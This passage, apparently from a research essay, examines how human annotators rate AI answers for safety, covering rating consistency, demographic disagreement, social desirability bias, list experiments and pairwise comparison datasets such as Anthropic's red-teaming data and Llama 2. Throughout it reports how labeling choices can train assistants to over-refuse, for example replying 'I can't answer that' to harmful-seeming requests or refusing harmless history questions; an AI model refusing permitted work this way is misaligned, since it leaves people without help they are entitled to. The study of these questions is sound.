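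Ghafouri and colleagues take the 13-point gap as a sign that unstable judgments make the overall ratings too permissive. But the ratio can also make annotators look inconsistent when they distinguish between requests on the same theme. For example, a theme might contain five requests about weapons, three about their history and two for building instructions. One annotator scores all five at 90. Another scores the historical questions at 10 and the instructions at 90. The second annotator has a clear and sensible view, but would probably count as less consistent because their ratings vary more within the theme. Their average is also much lower, at 42. If many annotators resemble the second one, a filter based on this ratio would discard careful judgments and leave a model more likely to refuse the history questions.

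The removed answers were probably a mixture of noise and real judgment. Scoring the same reactor request at 100 and 0 looks like noise, or at least a reaction to wording that no developer would want to train on. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all the inconsistency, because the researchers say it persisted among people who passed attention checks. Constructed preferences can also reflect real doubt. Someone who calls an answer harmful three times out of four may have a weak but genuine inclination, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer could reasonably train on it. They leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

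Kraus and Kroll suggest deciding this according to the task. If annotators are counting how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means someone has made a mistake. If they are identifying sexist language, they have to draw on their own experience, so their disagreement is worth recording. Rating harm often involves both kinds of task. Two annotators may disagree about the landlord's letter because one believes the invented statute exists, or because they have different ideas of what counts as intimidation. Only the first disagreement has a correct answer, and a developer can't tell from a single harm score which kind occurred.

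### Who disagrees with whom

Aroyo and colleagues built their dataset to compare groups of annotators, and recruited similar numbers of people from several ethnic groups. Which group agreed most depended on the statistic. Latino annotators agreed with one another significantly more than members of other groups did by a standard measure of reliability, but white annotators agreed most when measured by the share of people choosing the most popular answer. Multiracial annotators agreed least by that second measure, though there were only 13 of them.

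In a larger study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to requests that touched on gender and rated every answer for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers used a model without safety training so that some answers would be offensive. According to the study's extended version, they removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform ratings.

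About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed 85 percent of the time. This figure overstates the conflict because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different ratings. Still, the participants disagreed after reading the same one-sentence definitions, which fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that short definitions don't produce agreement.

Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and 21 percent less stereotypically biased. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of choosing a higher rating rather than a drop in the average score. Age, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. The study found larger differences in ratings of other qualities. For example, Black participants rated the answers 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives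 gave higher ratings than liberals for emotional awareness and sensitivity.

Annotators also disagreed a great deal within each group. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. Knowing that an annotator is a woman therefore doesn't help much in predicting how she will rate a particular answer. A developer who recruits a balanced group will avoid systematic bias, but will still have to decide how to handle the disagreement.

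Ali and colleagues tested several ways of doing that by training seven language models on the toxicity ratings and having an AI judge score the results.

| What the researchers did with the ratings | Change in the models' toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

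Keeping only unanimous ratings throws away most of the data, which may explain why it did so badly. But averaging reduces each answer to one label and still did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Majority voting erases strong minority objections. If two people score an answer 2 for toxicity and a third scores it 5, the majority label is 2, while the average is 3. The reduction also shrank from 0.242 to 0.198 when the researchers collapsed the five-point scale into a choice between toxic and not toxic.

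### What the annotator knows about the user

Even consistent annotators with a good guideline may not know who will act on an answer. Putting every spare dollar towards credit card debt is sensible advice for many people, but could be dangerous for someone with no savings and unpredictable medical bills.

For *Safe for Whom?*, researchers asked people with professional experience in health care or finance to invent clients who were more or less vulnerable to bad advice. Three leading models of 2025 then answered common questions about health and money. A rater scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile in view. For highly vulnerable clients, seeing the profile lowered the score from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For moderately vulnerable clients, it lowered the score by about a point on health questions but made little difference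 on financial ones. For the least vulnerable clients, the score stayed the same or rose slightly.

The researchers also added one, three or five personal facts to the user's question so that the models could adapt their advice. In one version, they chose the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention, and in another, the facts that professionals considered most relevant. Neither version fully eliminated the gap.

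The rater was an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, and the researchers did not validate its scores against human ones. The study therefore can't establish how much human annotators would change their ratings. But a person who sees only the question and the answer also lacks information about the user, and would have to imagine a typical one. Adding user profiles would fix this for harm to the user, but it would be expensive because every answer would need a rating for each kind of person who might receive it.

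### Rare harms and harms to other people

Safety ratings are much better than user feedback at finding rare harms, because developers can choose what annotators see. In the earlier invented example, 100 harmful answers among 10,000 produced only two thumbs-down. A developer using ratings could send all 100 to annotators, if it could find them, or pay people to provoke more. Aroyo and colleagues chose their 350 conversations from about 8,000 deliberately provocative ones, and made sure that half of the 350 were already labeled "unsafe". This selection makes the ratings useless for estimating how often ordinary users meet unsafe replies, but it gives annotators plenty of difficult cases to judge.

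Annotators can also consider people who aren't in the conversation. Annotators for the DICES dataset answered a group of questions about serious and immediate harm to individuals, groups or animals, whether or not they were connected to the request. A developer can likewise ask specifically about harm to the tenant, including when annotators choose the safer of two letters.

A detailed guideline also lets outsiders see which view the labels are supposed to apply and object to it, as Röttger and colleagues point out. A tenants' association could complain about a guideline that accepted false legal threats as firm negotiation, but it would struggle to find the same assumption in thousands of unexplained opinions. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the guideline. The public learned in 2021 of Facebook's 300 pages of instructions for its moderators because a whistleblower shared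 them.

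## Survey research on saying what one ought to say

Survey researchers have studied social desirability bias, the tendency to give the respectable answer, since the 1950s, mostly on subjects such as voting, drugs and prejudice. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74 percent of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63 percent (Blair, Coppock and Moor, *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, 2020).

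Some of those respondents may have misremembered, and voters may also be more willing to answer election surveys. But honest mistakes should go in both directions. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) describes a Norwegian experiment on self-reported voting in which 4.2 percent of people who answered by phone and 2.8 percent of those who answered online claimed a vote they had not cast. Only 0.3 percent in either group said they had not voted when they had. Annotators who have no opinion and answer at random would not lean to one side like this.

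### Deceiving others and deceiving oneself

People can distort their survey answers through impression management, where they knowingly conceal the truth, or through self-deception, where they believe the flattering answer. If a survey asks landlords whether they threaten tenants, one landlord may say no to hide it, while another may say no because they see their threatening letters as firm reminders. A promise of anonymity might change the first landlord's answer but not the second's.

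Blair and colleagues argue that this kind of bias requires four conditions. Respondents must have somebody in mind as they answer, who may be themselves. They must believe that this person can learn or guess their answer, and that this person prefers a particular answer. They must also expect to suffer for giving a different one, whether through embarrassment, losing money or something worse. The bias therefore tends to be stronger when the topic is sensitive, the audience is real and everyone knows the approved answer.

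People can disclose a behaviour to one audience and hide it from another. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) interviewed 19 computing students about their use of AI. Most hid it from classmates and instructors, sometimes by closing tabs or dimming their screens, but eight of them were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly.

### Whether paid annotators have a reason to shade their ratings

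The company that hires paid annotators can usually read every rating they give. Replacing their names with ID numbers may not reassure them. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research showing that worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large platform for online piecework, looked anonymous but could reveal personal information.

People share a clear norm for judging some AI answers but have none for others. Nearly everyone knows they are supposed to disapprove of a racist joke, but few could say how they are supposed to judge a chatbot that tells someone, "You don't have to talk to me."

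Rating an answer is also less sensitive than admitting to tax evasion, because annotators are only judging a text that somebody else asked for. They feel pressure only if their honest opinion would look bad, for example if they find the racist joke harmless or think the tenant deserves the threats. That pressure would push them towards rating the text "harmful". If safety ratings have this bias, it probably affects a minority of answers and makes assistants too cautious about content that is offensive but harmless.

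The cost of a wrong answer is mostly financial, since the company can reject the work or stop offering more. But a company does this when the labels look careless or don't match what it expects, not when the annotator seems like a bad person. Annotators therefore have a reason to guess what their employer wants, and researchers call the result a demand effect. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that what a researcher seems to expect may differ from what society approves of. Annotators who think the company is hunting for failures may mark more answers as harmful, and those who think it wants to prove its product safe may mark fewer. Social desirability would push both groups to condemn the landlord's letter. A developer can separate the two effects by telling annotators different things about the company's aims and checking whether their ratings change. (Following a written guideline is neither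 kind of bias, because that is what the company pays annotators to do.)

An annotator's private opinion may not be a better measure of harm than the answer they feel they ought to give. Blair and colleagues assume that each person has one true answer for the survey to recover, which makes sense for a question about voting. But an annotator might be privately untroubled by the landlord's letter and label it harmful only because a decent person would. The label would then be correct, even though it misrepresents the annotator's own view. This pressure to give the respectable answer may help a developer who wants to know whether the letter meets a standard, but it gives worse data to one who wants to forecast what annotators would choose for themselves. It harms both developers when respectable opinion is mistaken, as when annotators feel they ought to disapprove of frank medical advice about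 sex.

### Lists and coins

In a list experiment, people can admit to a view without revealing it to anyone. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees several harmless statements, and the other sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. Because chance decides who gets the longer list, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often, and the sensitive statement should account for any remaining difference:

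share who hold the view = mean count with the sensitive item − mean count without it

Suppose the sensitive statement is "I want an AI assistant to help me even if it hurts someone else". People with the short list agree with 2.10 statements on average, and people with the long list agree with 2.35. The difference is 0.25, so an estimated 25 percent of people hold this view. If only 15 percent admit to it when asked directly, the direct question misses 10 percentage points, or two in five of the people who hold it.

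The method assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and that they count honestly and correctly. It also doesn't hide the answers of people who agree with everything on the list, because anyone who sees their count can tell that they agree with the extra statement.

The main drawback of a list experiment is that it is less precise than a direct question, because only half the respondents see the sensitive statement and their views on the other statements add noise. Blair and colleagues show that for a view held by half the population, a direct question to 2,000 people has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, while a list experiment of the same size has one of 4.1. The list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise. In the earlier example, their formula gives a list experiment with 1,000 people a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly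 14 to 36 percent, which includes the 15 percent who admitted to the view directly. Researchers can halve the variance by giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive statement to one of them.

A survey after Kenya's 2007 election shows how noisy and how useful the method can be. Respondents counted how many of four ordinary campaign events had happened to them. Some lists also included receiving money from a party or politician, and others included voting for one because of such money. The counts that Blair and colleagues report imply that about 20 percent had received money and about 24 percent had voted because of it. The second share can't really be larger than the first, since nobody can be influenced by money they never received, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Direct questions gave a similar figure for receiving money but a much lower one for being influenced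 by it, so people seem to have been more willing to admit taking money than voting because of it.

Randomized response uses chance to conceal whether each person's answer is truthful. In a simple version, everyone flips a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and the rest say yes regardless. If 20 out of 100 people say no, they must be among the roughly 50 who got heads. The other 30 of those 50 truthfully answered yes, so the estimate is 30/50, or 60 percent. For a view that half the population holds, this method needs about three times as many people as a direct question to get the same precision, far fewer than a list experiment needs. But respondents have to trust the method. In an experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, fewer than 23 percent believed it made them completely anonymous, although most said they fully understood the instructions.

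Both methods can also make answers less accurate. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that checked list experiments against records of what each respondent had done, and in both the lists were less accurate than direct questions. In the study of Ugandan firms, about 18 percent of the reports of tax evasion from lists were false, compared with 5 percent from direct questions. The researchers blamed the complexity of the task. When a list experiment finds more support for a disapproved view than direct questions do, some of the extra support may therefore come from people who miscounted.

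A simpler approach is to ask directly but collect the answers anonymously, for example in a ballot box. Blair and colleagues think this may be the best choice where it is practical, because it adds no noise. It works only if respondents believe their answers are anonymous, and Bursztyn and colleagues warn that emphasizing anonymity too much can make a question seem more sensitive.

### How large the bias is

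Blair and colleagues gathered 264 list experiments, spanning about thirty years, in which the researchers had expected people to hide or exaggerate something. They compared each with a direct question on the same subject. The two results typically differed by less than 10 points. The table uses their results with the later corrections in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. A plus sign means more people agreed when asked directly.

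| Subject | Average gap (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | +14.2 | +7 to +21 |
| Having voted | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Selling a vote | −8.4 | −13.3 to −3.7 |
| Racial prejudice | +4 | −2.4 to +9.5 |
| Religious prejudice | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Everything that researchers expected people to hide | −3.5 | −5 to −2 |
| Everything that researchers expected people to exaggerate | +12 | +8 to +15 |

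The bias is largest when an honest answer could lead to prison. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost none in questions about prejudice, which are probably the closest of these subjects to a safety rating. This is a reason to doubt that polite annotators are hiding very different opinions about offensive content.

The averages don't rule out a larger bias in particular settings, though, and many of the studies were small. Blair and colleagues estimate that direct questions would probably have come closer to the truth in 98 of the 264 studies. They conclude, more cautiously, that average biases of 10 to 15 points are unlikely for most subjects. List experiments also can't detect self-deception, because people who deceive themselves believe their own flattering answers.

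Bursztyn and colleagues report more serious misreporting, based on studies that compared people's answers with individual records. In some of these studies, self-reports of business tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating came to less than half the true figure. In one, 85 percent of tax evaders denied having evaded tax.

Part of this conflict comes from the choice of subjects, because admitting to fraud can have serious consequences. Part comes from the arithmetic. If 8 percent of people commit fraud and 4 percent admit it, the survey has missed half the cases, but the gap is only 4 points. Rating a letter is more like expressing an opinion than confessing to a crime, so I would not expect

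 safety ratings to hide half of what annotators think.

### Choices with nothing at stake

Hypothetical bias can distort answers even when people feel no pressure to give the approved one. In *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 experiments that compared hypothetical payments with real ones. On average, people overstated how much they valued things by a factor of about three when payment was hypothetical.

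Moral choices can also change when people believe they are real, and not always towards selfishness. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told participants that five mice were about to get a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. Some participants believed the choice was real, although no mouse was shocked, and others only imagined it. Those who imagined it were about twice as likely to let the five mice be shocked. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas also didn't predict their choices in the real one. A developer therefore can't correct hypothetical answers just by assuming that people are less virtuous in practice.

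Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys about self-driving cars that might have to choose between their passengers and pedestrians. In the first, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people.

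A further survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that killed its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 when participants considered buying it. Participants in the last survey said they were less likely to buy a car if the law required such programming, putting their likelihood at 21, compared with 59 for an unregulated car.

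Participants were answering two different questions, one about what is right for everyone and one about what they wanted for themselves. Social desirability bias doesn't explain the results well, since participants openly gave the selfish answer. The results also don't show a conflict between words and deeds, because nobody bought a car. The landlord could just as sincerely want everyone else's AI assistant to refuse to write threatening letters. A survey about how assistants should behave would record that view but not what the landlord wants from their own assistant.

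### Shame about using AI

People may also hide how they use AI. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked students about their own use and their peers' use, on the theory that people are franker about others. Their anonymous survey covered 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, according to The Hechinger Report. Sixty percent said they used AI tools, but 90 percent said the average student did. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for their peers was four to five days.

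University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* argues that respondents and their peers belong to the same population, so the figures for the two groups should be close if everyone is honest and well informed. When the researchers asked a separate group of 98 undergraduates to explain the gap, the students mostly pointed to shame and the fear of seeming incapable. Imas thinks the true share of users is close to 90 percent, but acknowledges having no record of what students actually do.

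The gap between 60 and 90 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. If the second question asked whether the average student uses AI, as The Hechinger Report describes it, 90 percent is not an estimate of how many students do. If 60 percent of students used AI, the average student would be a user, and every well-informed respondent could truthfully say so. The gap in days per week doesn't have this problem, but students may overestimate their peers' use because they see and hear about ChatGPT all over campus. The researchers raise this possibility, and students often overestimate how much their peers drink.

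The gap was also close to zero at a liberal arts college. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students thought 64.5 percent of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, while 62.0 percent said they used it at least occasionally during the semester. The two questions don't match exactly, but both give shares of students.

Published papers let researchers compare disclosed with suspected AI use without relying on guesses about peers. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) describes a study of more than 75,000 papers by researchers at Peking University. Only about one in 40 of the papers in which they suspected the use of AI writing tools disclosed it. Some of those suspicions may be wrong, and some authors may have thought light editing didn't count. Still, a developer who relies on users to report how they use an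 assistant will probably hear little about embarrassing uses, such as the landlord's threatening letter.

### An experiment with the landlord's letter

*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used a list experiment to study cheating with chatbots among Vietnamese undergraduates. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) gave list experiments to language models instead of people. No published list experiment seems to have studied how people rate AI answers, but a developer could run one with the landlord's letter.

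Every annotator would read the landlord's request and the letter full of false threats. The sensitive statement would be "The assistant was right to write this letter". One group would say directly whether they agreed, knowing that the company could see their names. A second group would answer the same question anonymously. The remaining annotators would get lists of statements, with or without the sensitive one.

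Chupilkin's harmless statements were two true ones and two false ones, such as "Dolphins are mammals" and "The Earth is flat". That works for a language model, but nearly everyone would count two, so an annotator who reported three would reveal their opinion of the letter. Statements that are true of some people and not others hide that opinion better but add noise. The list could include "I have moved house in the past five years" and "I would rather get bad news by phone than by letter".

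To check that longer lists don't raise the count by themselves, Chupilkin added a placebo, the false statement "The Sun rises in the West", in some runs, and the average count didn't change. This check is worth copying with annotators, for example by adding "The letter is written in Latin" to their lists. If their count rose, the developer would know that some of them were guessing or miscounting.

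To detect demand effects, the developer could tell half of the named group that the company worries about harmful answers and the other half that it worries about needless refusals. Both concerns should be real, so that the developer doesn't have to lie to the annotators.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Anonymous answers and lists both show more approval of the letter than named answers | Annotators hide their opinions from the company |
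| Only the lists show more approval | Annotators doubt their anonymity, or the lists confuse them |
| Approval depends on what the company says it worries about | Annotators guess what their employer wants |
| All the groups give similar answers | An audience makes little difference, though annotators may still deceive themselves |

The experiment would need far more people than most safety datasets use. Suppose again that 15 percent of annotators approve of the letter under their names and 25 percent approve through lists. By Blair and colleagues' formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap would take about 1,000 annotators answering under their names and 2,900 answering through lists, or about 1,400 through lists if each person got two. The developer could repeat the experiment with the lawful notice and the statement "The assistant was right to refuse". If annotators endorsed that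 refusal more often under their names than in private, social pressure would be hiding over-refusal from the developer. Language models could not replace the annotators, because Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) found in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* that models imitating survey respondents also tend to give socially approved answers.

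## Choosing the safer of two answers

Many developers have annotators pick the safer of two answers instead of scoring each one. This avoids some problems with ratings, but the developer can't tell from the choice whether either answer was acceptable.

### Why developers compare answers

People use rating scales differently. Suppose a strict annotator gives the refusal to the landlord 5 out of 7 for safety and the threatening letter 2, while a lenient annotator gives them 7 and 6. Both think the refusal is safer. But if the developer has only the strict annotator's score for the refusal and the lenient annotator's score for the letter, the letter scores higher, 6 to 5. A comparison avoids this because the same person judges both answers.

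For some tasks, comparing two answers is also easier than scoring each one. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives the example of a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare. It is hard to decide whether such a poem deserves a 5 or a 6, but easier to pick the better of two poems. However, the paper notes that a choice doesn't show how much better the chosen answer is.

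Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) give a more practical reason in *Llama 2*, Meta's account of how it built a family of chat models. They chose comparisons mainly because this let them collect a wider variety of requests. Bai and colleagues point out that the developers of LaMDA, a Google chatbot from the same period, collected absolute ratings instead.

### Picking the more harmful answer

In the best-known early set of safety comparisons, Anthropic's red-teaming data from 2022, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies. Their instructions were headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), they chose topics within their own tolerance for risk and tried to get the assistant to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things".

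The crowdworkers also marked how strong each preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

The conversation continued from the reply the crowdworker picked, so it tended to become more harmful. A crowdworker playing the landlord would pick the threatening letter over the refusal and might then ask for something more frightening. The next two replies would both follow that letter.

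Bai and colleagues later regretted this design. It let crowdworkers explore how badly the assistant could behave, but after the first exchange the data contained almost no examples of good replies to harmful requests. Models learned from the comparisons what to avoid, and they could avoid it by simply replying "I can't answer that". The researchers would have preferred what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps talked the user out of it. They advised other developers to have people pick the better reply.

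In an early version, the researchers asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies but pick the less harmful one. Some found this confusing and often made mistakes. Such a mistake reverses the label, so the threatening letter enters the data as the safer answer.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of bad labels in Anthropic's published comparisons, which cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model that other developers had trained partly on these data still scored the rejected answer higher in 26 percent of about 160,800 pairs. The researchers also had a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 label the answers. It agreed with the human choice 86 percent of the time where the reward model had matched that choice both before and after training on the data, but only 34 percent of the time where the reward model had failed to match it both times.

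The researchers conclude that ambiguous or noisy entries explain part of the mismatch. Two models that agree with each other may share a bias, so the human label may be right in some of these cases. Label quality still matters because researchers keep using the labels. People downloaded the dataset about 108,000 times a month in the summer of 2024, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) used it to train a model.

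### What the choice leaves out

For Llama 2, Meta's annotators also wrote requests designed to provoke unsafe answers, but they picked the safer of two answers. Under their written guidelines, a good answer deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks and then gives further information if possible. Annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe on its own. Touvron and colleagues sorted the pairs by these labels and measured how often a reward model predicted the annotator's choice, which guessing would get right 50 percent of the time.

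| Preferred answer | Other answer | Share of pairs | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

In more than a third of the pairs, the preferred answer was unsafe, because the annotator had picked something like the milder of two threatening letters. In almost half, the rejected answer was safe, as when an annotator prefers a slightly more polite version of a lawful notice. Only 18 percent of the pairs contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, which is what most people would probably expect of every pair. Without the safety labels, a developer couldn't tell these cases apart.

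The shares would differ for ordinary requests or for better models. They also omit a fourth kind of pair, in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Touvron and colleagues removed these pairs because they believed people would prefer the safer answer, and they don't report how many they removed. Many were probably mistakes, but a count would have shown how often annotators picked an unsafe answer when told to pick the safer one.

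The reward model predicted choices very well when only one answer was safe. For the other 82 percent of pairs, it was right only about 58 percent of the time. A choice between two answers of similar safety may depend on small details or on the annotator's taste, which gives a reward model little to learn from.

Comparing more pairs of answers wouldn't show which answers are acceptable, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Suppose a model gives a harsh letter a harm score of 2 and a milder one 0.5. Scores of −1 and −2.5 would predict the same choices, because the difference is still 1.5. If scores above zero are unacceptable, both letters are unacceptable under the first pair of scores but acceptable under the second.

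Labeling each answer on its own as safe or unsafe shows where the boundary between the two lies. When Touvron and colleagues trained their reward model on these safety labels as well as the choices, the share of unsafe answers it recognized rose from 73.0 to 90.4 percent, while its accuracy at predicting choices rose only from 63.7 to 64.5 percent. The labels therefore contained much information about safety that the model had not learned from the choices.

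### Ranking help and harm separately

An overall choice between two answers also mixes their usefulness with their harmfulness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from Peking University that separates the two. It contains 44,600 requests, mostly written by language models to invite harmful answers, and about 265,000 answers with safety labels. Annotators compared 166,800 pairs of answers.

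They first checked each answer against 19 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, economic crime and animal abuse. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. A safe answer to a dangerous request was still safe. Unsafe answers received one of three levels of severity:

- **Minor** harm is brief, and people can recover from it without outside help.
- **Moderate** harm usually breaks the law and needs a response from the government or professionals.
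- **Severe** harm often affects whole groups and needs national or international resources.

About 72.5 percent of the unsafe answers were moderate. The landlord's letter would probably be moderate too, since it contains illegal threats against one person.

The annotators then ranked the two answers to each request twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one pair, both answers explained how to steal secrets from a government database, and both received the "severe" label. Annotators ranked one as more helpful and the other as less harmful. If they had made only one choice, they would have had to decide which quality mattered more, and the developer would not have known how they decided.

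The helpfulness ranking can also distinguish between refusals. The guidelines compare two answers to someone who wants to injure people with sulfuric acid. One just refuses, while the other also explains the danger and what to do if acid touches the skin. The guidelines rank the second as more helpful, so annotators can reward the kind of informative refusal that Anthropic's data lacked.

Ji and colleagues report high agreement, from 82.3 percent between crowdworkers and GPT-4 to 88.2 percent between the project manager and the researchers. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed 83.8 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent in Anthropic's study. But the annotators at Peking University saw GPT-4's suggested label and reasoning before they gave their own, so their judgments were not independent. GPT-4 then inspected a fifth of each batch, and the annotators had to redo the whole batch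 if fewer than 80 percent of the inspected items passed. Human inspectors applied a similar test with a threshold of 85 percent. These procedures partly explain the high agreement, which shows that the annotators applied the rules consistently but not that people would reach the same judgments on their own. The published figures don't include agreement between two crowdworkers.

Absolute labels also depend on the rubric used. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked the dataset against a rubric based on the standards of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. Some labels changed, mainly for borderline answers that presented facts neutrally but could still help someone do harm. The categories overlap too, so annotators may reasonably disagree about whether a fraud is "economic crime" or "white-collar crime".

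### When ratings and choices conflict

If ratings and comparisons measure the same thing, the answer with the higher rating should also win the comparison. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the answers in pairs and could call them equal. The researchers told both groups to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. They combined three people's judgments of each answer or pair and checked whether the ratings and the comparisons gave the same winner.

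| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie by both methods | 40.6% |
| A tie by one method and a winner by the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasize that the two methods disagreed on nearly 60 percent of pairs. Most of these disagreements involved a tie, though, and a tie between two ratings may only mean that a seven-point scale is too coarse to show a small difference. When both methods produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

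The agreement is still poor. If the ratings and choices had been unrelated but equally likely to produce ties, they would have matched on about 33 percent of pairs, so 40.6 percent is not much better than chance.

It's harder to tell whether the method caused the disagreement, because different people did the rating and the comparing, and people often disagree even when they use the same method. A fourth person's choice matched the combined choice of three others only 62.7 percent of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. The answers were also close in quality, and about 80 percent received a rating above 4. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers would need the same people to rate and compare the same answers, and to do each task twice to show how often they contradict themselves even with the same method.

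The explanations are also unclear. According to the paper's summary, annotators gave higher ratings to answers dense with information but preferred accuracy when comparing two answers. In an example later in the paper, however, the annotators comparing answers preferred the dense one, while those rating answers marked it down.

Whether people compare answers or rate them can affect which system looks better. The researchers trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picked answers with a reference model's, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, too close to show a clear winner.

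This provides little evidence about safety in particular. Harmlessness was one of three criteria, and most requests were ordinary, so few pairs probably involved a serious difference in harm.

### What older psychology predicts

Psychologists had known for decades that people can prefer one option when they choose between two and the other when they put a value on each. Three of their findings suggest how annotators might weigh safety against helpfulness.

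Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported preference reversals in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The second gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Many people chose the bet they were more likely to win but set a higher selling price on the other. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts at stake, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

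A cautious answer resembles the bet that is more likely to win, and a bold, detailed answer resembles the long shot. If the analogy holds, annotators might choose the cautious medical answer in a comparison and still say they would pay more for an assistant that gives the bold one. The explanation also implies that annotators would give extra weight to apparent danger when a scale is labelled "harmful" and to detail when it is labelled "useful".

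In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described the prominence effect, their finding that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to make it as good as another, a task called matching. In one problem, a road safety programme would hold annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and another would hold them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds of people chose the first programme. Other people saw the same problem with one cost missing and filled in a figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Hardly any of their figures implied that saving 70 more lives was worth an extra $43 million.

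Suppose an annotator compares these two answers:

| | Safety (out of 7) | Helpfulness (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 3 |
| Answer B | 5 | 7 |

In a matching task, an annotator might say that A would be as good as B if A's helpfulness were 5. A's actual helpfulness is only 3, so this answer implies that B is better. But the same annotator may pick A when asked to choose, because A is safer and safety seems more important. Overall choices would then exaggerate how much helpfulness people are willing to give up for safety, and a model trained on them could refuse too often. If the person choosing cares most about getting help, as a user voting on their own request might, choices would instead exaggerate the value of helpfulness.

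An instruction to judge only safety avoids this trade-off as long as annotators follow it. Ji and colleagues also collected overall choices for the pairs that their annotators ranked separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A researcher could count how often the overall choice favours the less harmful answer when the two rankings conflict. That would show how much weight annotators give safety when they choose, but a test of the prominence effect would also need a matching task.

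Christopher Hsee's 1996 experiments compared joint evaluation, where people see the options side by side, with separate evaluation, where they see only one. One experiment used two music dictionaries, the first with 10,000 entries and a like-new look, the second with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay about $19 for the first and $27 for the second. People who saw only one would pay about $24 for the first or $20 for the second. A torn cover is easy to judge alone, but most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000.

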